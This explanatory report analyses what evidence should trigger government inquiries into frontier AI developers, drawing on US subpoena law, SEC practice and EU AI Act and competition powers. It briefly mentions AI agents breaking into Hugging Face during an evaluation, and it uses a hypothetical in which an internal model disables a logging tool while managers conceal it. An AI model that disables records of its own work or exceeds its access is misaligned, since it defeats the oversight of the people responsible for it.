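# What evidentiary threshold should trigger a government inquiry into an AI developer

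## What a government inquiry is and what an evidentiary threshold does

A government inquiry into a company is any official step to find out facts about it, from a letter with a few questions to a search of its offices. An inquiry does not determine guilt, but the law usually requires an authority to have some reason before it takes the more intrusive steps. The evidentiary threshold for a step is the amount and kind of evidence the authority must have before taking it. A high threshold keeps officials out of businesses that have done nothing wrong, but it also keeps them from learning about wrongdoing at other businesses and about products that nobody yet knows to be dangerous.

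An evidentiary threshold is harder to set for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because their systems improve quickly and evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They are writing about AI policy in general, but acting too early does less harm with an inquiry than with a ban, since a mistaken request for documents takes up lawyers' time and exposes some business secrets but does not stop any product.

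That drawback is still real, and US judges worried about it long before AI. In 1924 the U.S. Supreme Court, in a case about tobacco companies' records, refused to believe that Congress had meant to let an agency "direct fishing expeditions into private papers" in case they held evidence of a crime. *Agency Power to Investigate* recounts that courts then enforced an agency's subpoena (an order to produce documents or testify) only if the agency had probable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. Probable cause means, roughly, facts that make a violation fairly likely. Courts relaxed the rule from the 1940s on. Today an agency's own subpoena ordinarily needs no probable cause, so investigators can use it from the beginning of an inquiry. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* reports that critics call the power easily abused.

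### Frontier developers and deployment

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave as examples models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Deployment means making a model available to users outside the company. Internal deployment means the company's own staff use the model, often before outside users do or instead of them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal deployment gives regulators none of the usual outside signals, such as user complaints, press coverage or researchers' tests. Safeguards also tend to be weaker inside companies, which often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform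 for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, not serving customers.

### The ladder of investigative steps

Investigative steps differ in how much they take from a company, and they can be put in rising order of intrusion.

The mildest form of inquiry is the routine report, which every company a law covers must file whether or not anyone suspects it of anything. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires one. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets.

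The next step is a voluntary question, which the company may decline to answer. The European Union's AI Act has a formal version called a "structured dialogue". Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, open such a dialogue before the Commission demands anything. A company that knows a demand may follow will probably not feel very free to refuse.

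A company cannot choose whether to answer a compulsory information demand. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These requirements protect the company by letting it see what the Commission is looking for and object if the request goes beyond its stated purpose.

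Compelled testing lets the authority examine the product itself instead of relying on the company's account. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows the Commission to demand ordinary access to an AI model through a programming interface, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which are in effect the model), and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while evaluators interact with it. Access may extend to every level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging that would record what the evaluators did.

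In a search of premises, officials look for evidence themselves, so the company no longer chooses what to hand over. Search usually ranks as more intrusive than testing. That order is clearly right for a salt company or a bank, but it is debatable for a frontier developer, because the model weights involved in testing may be worth more than all the company's files.

When an authority opens formal proceedings, it announces that it is considering a decision against the company. This raises the stakes for the company but also gives it rights. Under the 2026 regulation, it has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, and it can ask to see the file. The top step of the ladder is the interim order, which stops the company from doing something before the case is over. The regulation lets the Commission use one to keep a model off the market. An interim order does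 not establish facts, so strictly it is not an inquiry, but it belongs on the ladder because it is the most an authority can do while it is still investigating.

The steps of an inquiry can be ranked by how intrusive they are, but an authority need not take them in that order. The Commission may send information requests, test models and even issue interim orders before it opens proceedings.

### What an evidentiary threshold is not

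The evidentiary threshold applies near the start of a case, when officials do not yet know what happened. People often confuse it with the standard of proof, which is how sure a decision-maker must be to find a violation at the end. A company that objects to a request for documents because the authority has no proof is making this mistake, since the authority needs the documents largely because it lacks proof.

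A scope threshold determines who a law covers. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places extra duties on those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Crossing either threshold is not a sign of wrongdoing. Bommasani and colleagues consider such thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that policymakers be able to adjust both the metrics and the cutoffs as the technology changes.

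Still, a scope threshold can work like an evidentiary one. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts, such as how much computing power went into training, to know whether a company falls under the law, but often cannot compel the company to provide them until it knows that the law applies. Outsiders can at least estimate these facts for a model on public sale, but the regulator may have nothing to start from when a company uses a model only internally.

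Whether an agency opens an inquiry also depends on its priorities. Authorities have limited staff and drop many cases that would easily clear the legal threshold. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised that agencies leave undoubted powers unused for lack of funds or because other concerns are more pressing, and held that they do not lose those powers by not using them. The absence of an inquiry is therefore weak evidence that the authority lacked grounds for one.

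### One fact, seven steps

A hypothetical case shows why each step of an inquiry needs its own threshold, rather than one threshold for the whole inquiry. An engineer who has just resigned from Fennimore AI, an invented company that trains frontier models, emails the authority. The engineer writes that in March, Fennimore's newest internal model switched off a logging tool while working on the company's code, and that managers decided to tell nobody. The email is signed but has no documents attached. Suppose the authority has every power on the ladder, on grounds borrowed from the EU and US rules.

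| Step | Ground for taking it | Is the email enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine report | A date in the calendar | Makes no difference; the report is due anyway |
| Voluntary question | None | Yes |
| Information demand | A stated purpose within the authority's remit | Yes |
| Compelled testing | Gaps left by an information demand, or a systemic risk to investigate | Not yet on the first ground; arguably on the second |
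| Search of premises | A judge's finding of probable cause | Probably not, without a document or a second witness |
| Formal proceedings | Conduct that can lead to a fine | Perhaps, but premature |
| Interim order | Urgent risk of serious damage, plus an apparent violation | No |

The testing row follows the European Commission's *Article 92*. To check compliance, the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. On the morning the email arrives it has gathered nothing, so it cannot evaluate the model on this ground, however honest the engineer is. The interim order fails because the 2026 regulation requires a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning a violation that appears on the face of the evidence before the company has answered, and it is not obvious that Fennimore has broken any rule.

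The Morton Salt case involved the same kind of gap. The Federal Trade Commission, a US agency that polices unfair competition, had obtained an order against twenty salt producers and their trade association over how they priced and sold salt. The producers filed reports to show they had complied. About four years later, the Commission ordered them to report again in detail, with prices, terms of sale and freight rates since January 1944. It had no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices. Two producers refused and called the order a fishing expedition.

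In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), the Supreme Court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the Federal Trade Commission's demand for reports was a fishing expedition. The justices wrote that if the Commission had asked a court to order the reports, the court could properly have required some evidence of probable violation, and the Commission "had at most a suspicion". But the Commission had used its own power to demand the reports, and for that even "official curiosity" was enough.

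### Four forms of trigger

A trigger is the fact or event that makes a step lawful or obligatory. Triggers come in four forms that differ in how much suspicion they require.

A date requires no suspicion whatever. SB 53's three-monthly summaries fall due because three months have passed.

An event threshold is met when something has happened, even if nobody is at fault. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The weakness of this threshold is that the developer is usually the first to know about an incident and decides whether it fits the definition.

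Traditionally, an authority opens an inquiry when it has some reason to suspect that a company has broken a rule. Probable cause is a strong version of this standard, and other fields of law use weaker ones.

A suspicion of risk can justify an inquiry even when no one suspects that a rule has been broken. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it need not allege that the provider has done anything unlawful. The Commission may then demand information and test the model. Article 92 also treats checking compliance and investigating systemic risk as separate grounds for evaluating a model.

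The difference matters because a dangerous model may break no law. Many of the duties in a statute like SB 53 concern the large developer's conduct, such as writing, publishing and following a safety framework and making no misleading statements about it. A company could do all of this and still have a model with a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw when the framework was written. The EU AI Act addresses a similar problem for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category separate from general-purpose models. Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that such a system complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must require the operator to remove the danger.

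*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as ones that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the safety practices it proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model has those capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has since become less reliable, so this uncertainty can continue after release.

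Suspicion of risk can justify more than questions. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider take measures to reduce a risk once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. This threshold is much higher than the panel's "reason to suspect", but it requires no infringement. An interim order requires both danger and an apparent infringement, so it can't be used against a model that is dangerous but lawful.

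The engineer's email about Fennimore may or may not point to a violation. SB 53 would class the episode as a critical safety incident if the model hid from the company what it had done to the logging tool, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fennimore's failure to report it within 15 days would then be a violation. If the model openly switched the tool off as a clumsy shortcut to finish a job, Fennimore probably had nothing to report and broke no rule, although a safety regulator would still want to know that an AI model had disabled the records of its own work. An authority that may act only on suspicion of a violation can investigate the first case but not the second, and when the email arrives it cannot tell which one it has without asking.

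## Inquiry without suspicion, and the securities regulator's practice

*Morton Salt* was the second of three cases in which the Supreme Court let US agencies demand company records without showing that anyone had probably broken the law. An agency still needs authority from Congress, and a judge can refuse to enforce its demand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, has this authority and has set some of its own limits on using it.

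### Three cases about company records

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court considered two newspaper companies' refusal to hand over records subpoenaed by the Wage and Hour Administrator, who enforced the federal minimum-wage law. The Administrator wanted to know whether the law covered the companies and, if so, whether they were breaking it. The companies argued that a court should first decide whether the law covered them, and that the subpoenas were a fishing expedition that violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

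The justices answered that no search had taken place, because no officer had tried to enter the companies' offices against their will and the companies had been able to object before a judge. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for a warrant, but the Court required much less for a demand for corporate records. A judge need only find that Congress authorized the investigation, that its purpose is one Congress may pursue, and that the documents are relevant. Relevance is far easier to show than suspicion, since a newspaper's payroll is relevant to whether it underpays its staff even if it pays them well.

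The ruling also bears on the circular problem of coverage that Kwon and Casper describe. The Court let the Administrator demand records to determine whether a company was covered, because companies could otherwise stop most investigations at the outset. By the same reasoning, a US agency with subpoena power under an AI statute could ask a developer how much computing power it had used before knowing whether the developer met the statute's threshold for coverage. The subpoena power would have to come from the statute, since *Oklahoma Press* does not create it.

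The Administrator had claimed reasonable grounds to believe that Oklahoma Press was violating the law, so the case did not quite test whether an agency may investigate without suspicion. *Morton Salt* came closer, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had no evidence of a new violation. The salt producers argued that the law should presume they were obeying the earlier order. Justice Jackson, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, asked whether the order must then "rest upon respondents' honor" until evidence of a violation happened to reach the Commission.

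Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to charge someone with a serious crime and can demand evidence before deciding. A grand jury can investigate merely because it suspects that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that ..." Courts wait for others to bring them disputes, and Jackson saw no reason to impose their practices on an agency whose job is to find violations. The comparison is slightly too favorable to agencies, because grand jurors serve for a limited term, while an agency has a permanent staff and a head with policies to promote.

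Under *Morton Salt*, an inquiry must still be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Court also suggested that it might protect a company from an agency that let daily fines accumulate while avoiding a court test of its order. But a company that finds a demand too heavy should first ask the agency to narrow it. Neither salt producer had done so, and both had denied that the FTC could demand the reports at all. Both were also already under an order for past misconduct, so although the "official curiosity" passage covers companies with clean records, the Court was not deciding a case about one.

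The third case, the Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964), concerned a laundry's tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had already examined the returns for 1958 and 1959, and the three-year limit for claiming more tax, which does not apply to fraud, had passed. An IRS agent summoned the laundry's president, Powell, to produce the records again. The agent claimed to suspect inflated expenses but would not explain why. An appeals court refused to enforce the summons unless the IRS had information that might make a reasonable person suspect fraud.

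The Supreme Court reversed that decision, partly because such a rule would force the IRS to litigate the very subject it wanted to investigate. Instead, the IRS must show four things:

- The investigation has a legitimate purpose.
- The inquiry may be relevant to that purpose.
- The IRS does not already have the information.
- Its officials have followed the steps that the tax code requires.

One of those steps was a written notice that a second examination was necessary. Congress had introduced this requirement in 1921, after taxpayers complained about repeated visits from overzealous examiners. Agents needed a superior's approval, and the Court declined to add an evidentiary threshold that Congress had left out. Three justices dissented, and Justice Douglas wrote that a judge should at least be satisfied that the IRS was not reopening closed years capriciously.

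*Powell* also provides the main protection against bad faith by barring courts from enforcing a summons issued to harass a taxpayer or to pressure the taxpayer into settling another dispute. But the taxpayer has to prove the improper purpose, which is hard when the evidence is in the agency's files.

If the authority that received the engineer's email about Fennimore AI worked under these rules, it could demand the March logs from the disabled tool and the managers' messages about it. A demand for everything the company had ever written about safety would probably fail, because that could cover almost anything at a frontier developer. So would a demand for the engineers' medical records, which have nothing to do with the logging tool. If the logs were enormous, Fennimore could ask for a narrower request, and would be wise to ask the authority before going to a judge. The authority would never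 have to show that the engineer's story was probably true.

### What the SEC learns before it asks

Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC investigate "as it deems necessary to determine whether any person has violated" the Act, is violating it or is about to. Under this wording, the SEC can investigate at its discretion, without first knowing or suspecting that there is a violation.

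The SEC learns much of what it knows from filings, before any investigation begins. A company that sells shares to the public must file an annual report with audited accounts, and shorter reports during the year. It must also file a report, generally within four business days, when certain events happen, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. These reports are public, so investors, journalists and rival firms also read them and may notice inconsistent figures. SB 53's regular summaries resemble the annual and shorter reports, except that they go to a state office and not to the public, and its incident reports resemble the reports of specific events.

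Brokers, who trade securities for customers, and investment advisers generally also have to register with the SEC or a state. Under Section 17(b) of the Exchange Act, the SEC can examine a registered broker's records at any time, without a complaint. An ordinary listed company, such as a carmaker, files its reports but does not face these examinations. Brokers do because they handle other people's money, and customers usually cannot tell that it is missing until they ask for it back.

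This arrangement lets the SEC inspect a broker's books without a particular reason and without having to inspect every company in the country. Article 92 does not give the AI Office the same freedom when it checks a model's compliance. Whether a frontier developer should be treated more like the carmaker or the broker depends on how much harm it could do before outsiders noticed.

### From a newspaper article to a subpoena

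Section 21(a) requires no suspicion, but the SEC usually has some before it investigates. Its regulation on enforcement, 17 CFR 202.5, provides that the staff generally make a preliminary investigation when "it appears that there may be violation" of the securities laws. The staff may get that impression from complaints, other agencies, or their own reading of company filings. At this stage "no process is issued or testimony compelled", so answering the SEC's questions is voluntary.

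Under the SEC's Enforcement Manual, revised in February 2026, staff first sort tips and usually forward the credible and substantive ones for a closer look. They may then open a "matter under inquiry", a short preliminary review, if a sufficiently credible source or set of facts suggests that the review could lead to an enforcement case. The source can be a newspaper article. The Manual describes this threshold as low because the review is meant to gather the facts needed to decide whether a full investigation is worthwhile. A senior manager must approve the review, and staff should generally close it or turn it into an investigation within sixty days.

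Opening an investigation requires more. Staff ask whether the facts suggest a possible violation involving fraud or other serious misconduct, and then whether the case deserves their time, given the likely losses, the number of investors harmed and whether the conduct is continuing. The threshold therefore depends on both the evidence and the stakes, so a weak tip about a huge, ongoing fraud may get further than a strong tip about a small fraud that ended years ago.

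This gives a company little to use in court, because the Manual is internal guidance and creates no enforceable rights (Quinn Emanuel, *Securities Enforcement Update*, 2026).

SEC staff need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas. The order names the officers who may demand documents and take testimony under oath. To get one, the staff write a memo describing the conduct and the laws it may have violated. If the enforcement director's office approves the memo, the SEC's commissioners decide whether to issue the order. The order does not mean that anyone has concluded there was a violation. Anyone the SEC compels to give evidence may ask to see the order.

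The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the commissioners let the director of enforcement issue formal orders in 2009 and took the power back on March 10, 2025. Whiteford's *The SEC Rewrote Its Enforcement Manual* explains that a formal order now needs a majority vote of the commissioners. The 2025 rule did not change the evidence required, but a lawyer who must persuade a majority of commissioners will probably want a stronger memo than one who must persuade a supervisor. The vote also takes time, which matters if records are disappearing. It is a better check on overeager staff than on commissioners who have a grudge.

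### How many inquiries end in a case

The SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and closed 1,095 matters without filing one. It had never before published the second number, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement results and priorities fiscal year 2025* reports that 84 of the 456 actions were about late filings and 69 followed on from earlier cases. The other 303 were "standalone" actions, the kind that an investigation normally produces, and they make up about 22% of the combined total of standalone actions and closed matters.

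The 22% figure is only a rough guide to how often an inquiry leads to a case. The actions filed in one year come from inquiries opened over several earlier years, and one inquiry can produce more than one action. Staff may also drop a matter because the time limit has run out or something more important has come up, so a closed matter does not always mean the company was innocent. Still, if the SEC could open a matter only when a violation was more likely than not, well over 22% would probably end in a case.

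The SEC does a lot of sorting before that point. It received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the same year, or about 38 for each matter that ended in a standalone action or was closed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Many companies therefore never hear about the complaints against them. The companies in the 1,095 closed matters may have paid lawyers for months, but the figures do not show how much they paid or how many received a subpoena.

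The number of cases has since dropped. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives 348 actions for fiscal 2026 and reports that the SEC's enforcement leaders do not measure success by counting cases.

### Entering the building

The rules are stricter when officials want to enter a building. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let a housing inspector into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the tenant but made the warrant easy to get. The city could rely on reasonable standards for inspecting an area, such as the time since the last inspection or the age and condition of the buildings, without evidence that his particular home broke the housing code.

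*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) applied much the same rule to business premises. A federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the nonpublic areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused entry, and the Supreme Court held that the agency needed a warrant. The agency could get one with specific evidence of a violation, or by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how workers were spread across industries.

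The warrant's purpose here, unlike in a criminal case, is to keep the individual inspector from choosing whom to visit. The owner in *Barlow's* could not tell whether he had been selected through a real process or because the inspector disliked him, but a judge who reads the plan can check. The Court allows officials to inspect businesses with a long history of close supervision, such as liquor and gun dealers, without a warrant. Frontier developers would have trouble fitting that description, because hardly anyone supervised them until recently.

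An authority with a power of inspection might therefore not need the engineer's email to inspect Fennimore. There are so few frontier developers that a neutral plan could cover each of them once a year, and a judge could approve a visit to Fennimore because its turn had come. Searches for evidence of a crime require the stronger kind of probable cause, which the email alone probably could not supply. An inspector on a routine visit could ask to see how the company keeps logs, but could not use the visit as cover for a criminal search.

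### Demands meant to punish

A power that needs no suspicion is also easy to misuse. Officials who want to hurt a critic can demand records, and the critic will have to pay lawyers and hand over private correspondence even if no case follows.

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the US media, accused the FTC of doing this. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Several companies stopped advertising there, and X sued Media Matters. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then sent Media Matters civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, and federal judges blocked both. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) recounts that the FTC sent its own demand in May 2025, under a new chair who had spoken publicly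 against advertising boycotts. The FTC was investigating whether Media Matters had illegally colluded with advertisers.

The FTC's demand was very broad. It included all of the nonprofit's studies of advertising on social media, the data and code behind them, and its regular financial statements and budgets, according to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington.

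Under the general rule, Media Matters should have waited to object until the FTC went to court. But earlier decisions in the same circuit let judges hear some free-speech challenges under the First Amendment before an agency tries to enforce its demand, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog. Media Matters sued in June 2025, and in August a district judge blocked the demand as likely retaliation for the nonprofit's reporting. In October the appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to lift the block while the FTC appealed. The majority observed that the demand did not identify "what, if any, law Media Matters was being investigated for possibly violating", but added that the FTC could still try to prove that it would have sent the demand anyway.

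The case ended without a final ruling. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026, three days after the appeals court heard argument, explaining that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. In May both sides agreed to end the appeal, and Media Matters dropped its suit. Media Matters announced that the FTC had confirmed the group was not a current target and had promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. That promise protects only Media Matters. The court decisions are more useful to others, but they were preliminary, and the appeals court never ruled on the appeal itself.

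The newspapers in *Oklahoma Press* also invoked the First Amendment, but lost because the wage law treated them like any other business. Media Matters won its injunction because the judge thought the FTC had singled it out for what it published. A company that receives the same safety questions as all its competitors would therefore struggle to argue that they were retaliation.

Even a successful challenge to a government demand can come after the recipient has done much of the work of responding. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes a brief arguing that the burden of responding to an investigation can itself be the punishment. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, received an FTC demand in the same month as Media Matters. It handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions before it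 went to court. The FTC later withdrew that demand too.

In the spring of 2026, the Supreme Court made it easier to sue over a subpoena before a court orders compliance. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian organization that counsels pregnant women against abortion, for the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of its donors. The state wanted to ask a sample of them whether they had been misled into thinking the centers provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026). First Choice sued in federal court, and the dispute became whether it had standing, meaning an injury serious enough to let it sue, when no state court had yet ordered it to comply.

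All nine justices agreed that the demand for sensitive donor information harmed First Choice's First Amendment rights before any judge enforced it, as *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (King & Spalding, 2026) explains. Donors who fear that the state will call them may stop giving at once. Two days after the ruling, Media Matters was citing it against the FTC, according to *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026).

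First Choice has not yet defeated the subpoena, though. The Supreme Court's ruling in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to a federal appeals court, and Whitehurst (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center on First Amendment grounds*, called the win procedural. Alliance Defending Freedom's page *Platkin v. First Choice Women's Resource Centers* lists the related state case as active. The organization's lawyers complain there that the attorney general has not pointed to any substantive evidence of wrongdoing. Under *Morton Salt*, that complaint would not normally be enough to defeat a subpoena, and the 2026 ruling concerned when a target may go to federal court, not how much evidence the state needs.

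Neither case would help an AI developer much if the authority wanted ordinary technical records. Suppose Fennimore's chief executive testifies against the governor's AI bill, and a week later the state demands the company's correspondence with journalists. Fennimore would have a good argument for going straight to federal court, especially if the governor had boasted about the demand. If the state asked instead for the March logs from the disabled tool, its claim would be much weaker, even if the governor were just as angry. The company would have to prove the state would not have asked without the testimony, and the engineer's email gives the state an obvious reason to ask.

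## Reasonable suspicion, and the antitrust authorities' practice

The SEC may investigate at its discretion, while a criminal search requires probable cause. Reasonable suspicion, a threshold that American courts developed for police officers on the street, falls between the two. Antitrust authorities, which act against cartels, monopolies and harmful mergers, need something close to reasonable suspicion for their most intrusive steps and much less for the others.

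### What counts as reasonable suspicion

In October 1963, Cleveland detective Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop window, about a dozen times in all, and then talk to a third man, as Citizendium's *Terry v. Ohio* recounts. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery. He patted down the coat of one of the men, John Terry, and felt a pistol. Terry received a sentence of one to three years for carrying a concealed weapon, according to the opinion reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*.

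McFadden had no probable cause, since it is legal to walk past a window repeatedly. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), eight of the nine justices still upheld the conviction. They weighed the need for the search against the intrusion, as the Court had done a year earlier in a case about San Francisco's housing inspectors, and concluded that a brief stop and a pat-down require less evidence than an arrest. The officer must still be able to point to "specific and articulable facts", not just a hunch. An officer may stop and question someone whom the facts connect to a crime, but may pat that person down only if the facts suggest that the person is armed and dangerous.

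In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court said that reasonable suspicion is a considerably lower standard than "more likely than not" and a lower one than probable cause. Unlike official curiosity, it requires some facts about the particular target, even if those facts could have an innocent explanation.

Two Supreme Court decisions show when an anonymous tip can support reasonable suspicion. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), a caller told police that a woman would leave a particular apartment at a particular time and drive to a named motel with cocaine. Officers watched most of this happen before they stopped her, and the Court narrowly accepted the stop, because someone who can predict a person's movements probably knows that person's business. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller described a young man at a bus stop and said he had a gun. He did have one, but the justices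 unanimously rejected the search, because anyone passing by could have described his clothes. The email about Fennimore AI is stronger evidence than either call, because the engineer signed it, worked at the company, and named the month and the tool.

### Three powers of the European Commission

The European Commission enforces two main prohibitions in EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements and coordination that restrict competition, and Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. Regulation 1/2003 sets out the Commission's investigative powers, and the AI Office's powers under the EU AI Act are partly modelled on it.

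Article 17 of the regulation lets the Commission examine a whole industry when rigid prices, the pattern of trade between member states "or other circumstances" suggest that competition may not be working. Such a sector inquiry requires no suspicion of any one company. In January 2008 the Commission opened one into pharmaceuticals because fewer new medicines were reaching the market and cheap generic versions sometimes seemed to arrive late. It began with unannounced inspections of several drug companies, but stressed that it did not have any particular wrongdoing by them in mind. The Commission can therefore inspect a company it does not suspect, provided that it is studying the industry.

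Article 18 covers information requests. A company may ignore a simple request from the Commission, though it risks a fine if it gives misleading answers. It must reply to a request made by formal decision. Either way, the Commission must state its purpose and may ask only for what is necessary. Courts apply these requirements quite strictly to formal decisions. In 2011, more than two years after its first raids on the industry, the Commission sent cement makers a very long questionnaire by formal decision. In 2016 the EU's highest court annulled the decision addressed to HeidelbergCement because the Commission had been investigating long enough that it should have explained its suspicions much more precisely.

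Article 20 allows the Commission to inspect companies, which must submit if it orders the inspection by formal decision. Inspectors may enter offices without warning, copy records and ask staff to explain them. No judge approves the decision beforehand unless national law requires it, for example when the police have to help. But the EU courts require the Commission to have "sufficiently serious indicia" of an infringement before it orders an inspection, meaning evidence strong enough to support a suspicion. Under Article 21, inspecting a director's home also requires a national judge's approval and a "reasonable suspicion" that relevant records are there.

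In its 2014 rulings on the cement questionnaires, the General Court, the EU's lower court, used similar language about serious indicia for compulsory information requests. A raid may therefore not require correspondingly stronger evidence than a compulsory questionnaire, even though it is more intrusive. The threshold drops more for simple requests and sector inquiries.

### The raid on Michelin

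In January 2024 the Commission raided Michelin and other tyre makers on suspicion that they had coordinated the prices of replacement tyres. It had no complaint and no informant. According to Goodwin (2025), a law firm's account of the case, the Commission had searched several hundred thousand transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, across many industries. It searched for two sets of two-word phrases, nearly 100 about strategic decisions and more than 400 about what competitors were doing or might do. The big tyre makers' calls ranked among the top five or ten in the whole collection.

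Some industry will always come first in such a ranking, so coming first is weak evidence of guilt by itself. Tyre makers might talk about competitors often because analysts keep asking about them. Officials therefore read the flagged passages themselves. In them, executives said how competitors should set prices, whether their own company meant to lead or follow, and how they expected rivals to react. The Commission noted that no law required such statements and that executives in comparable industries did not usually make them.

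In *Michelin v Commission* (T-188/24), Michelin asked the General Court to annul the inspection decision and order the return of everything the inspectors had taken, according to the notice of the action on EUR-Lex. On July 9, 2025, the court upheld the decision for the main period under suspicion and annulled it for an earlier one.

Cartel Damage Claims' *Fear of talking?* (2025) reports that, for the main period, the court thought it reasonable to combine counting phrases with reading them. Under the test set out in the digest published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, indicia need not prove an infringement, because the raid is meant to find out whether there was one. They may be open to more than one interpretation, as long as the Commission's is plausible. The court weighs them together, so several weak ones can support one another. Michelin had argued that its executives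 were only meeting their duty to inform investors, but the court held that a statement can satisfy financial regulation and still help competitors to coordinate.

The Commission's case for the earlier period failed because the same search had found nothing from those years. At the hearing the Commission acknowledged that it had not identified any statement from that period that suggested coordination, and it could not explain why. It relied instead on later calls in which executives looked back at how the industry had handled rising raw material costs. The court found that these remarks described the past and revealed no plans about future prices. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, says the judges thought the lack of results made the Commission's theory less plausible. That seems right. An authority that treats search results as evidence of coordination should also treat a lack of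 results as evidence against it, because otherwise screening can only increase suspicion.

According to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025), the Commission cannot use what its inspectors seized about the earlier period, because its indicia covered only the main one. This protection is useful, but it came a year and a half after inspectors had copied the contents of laptops and phones. Michelin also had to sue to learn what the indicia were, since an inspection decision must state the suspicions but not the evidence behind them. In *Barlow's*, by contrast, the workplace inspector had to satisfy a judge before entering.

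Michelin had also objected that a written request would have been enough. The court disagreed because, although executives had made the suspicious statements in public, the drafts and internal discussions behind them were private, and a company with advance notice could destroy that evidence. The Commission had to show only that an inspection suited the needs of the investigation, not that the matter was especially grave or urgent.

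Companies usually lose such challenges, as Goodwin points out, though there have been other partial wins. In 2018 the General Court narrowed an inspection of the Czech railway company České dráhy because the Commission had evidence about its fares on only one route, but the inspection decision also covered others. In 2023 the EU's highest court entirely annulled a decision to inspect Casino, a French supermarket group, because officials had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which they based their suspicion. The information may have been accurate, but without proper records nobody could check it afterwards.

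Michelin said on July 17, 2025 that it did not intend to appeal (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case*, 2025). The Commission told reporters it would study the ruling (Rubber Journal Asia, *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids*). The underlying investigation of the tyre makers was still open that September.

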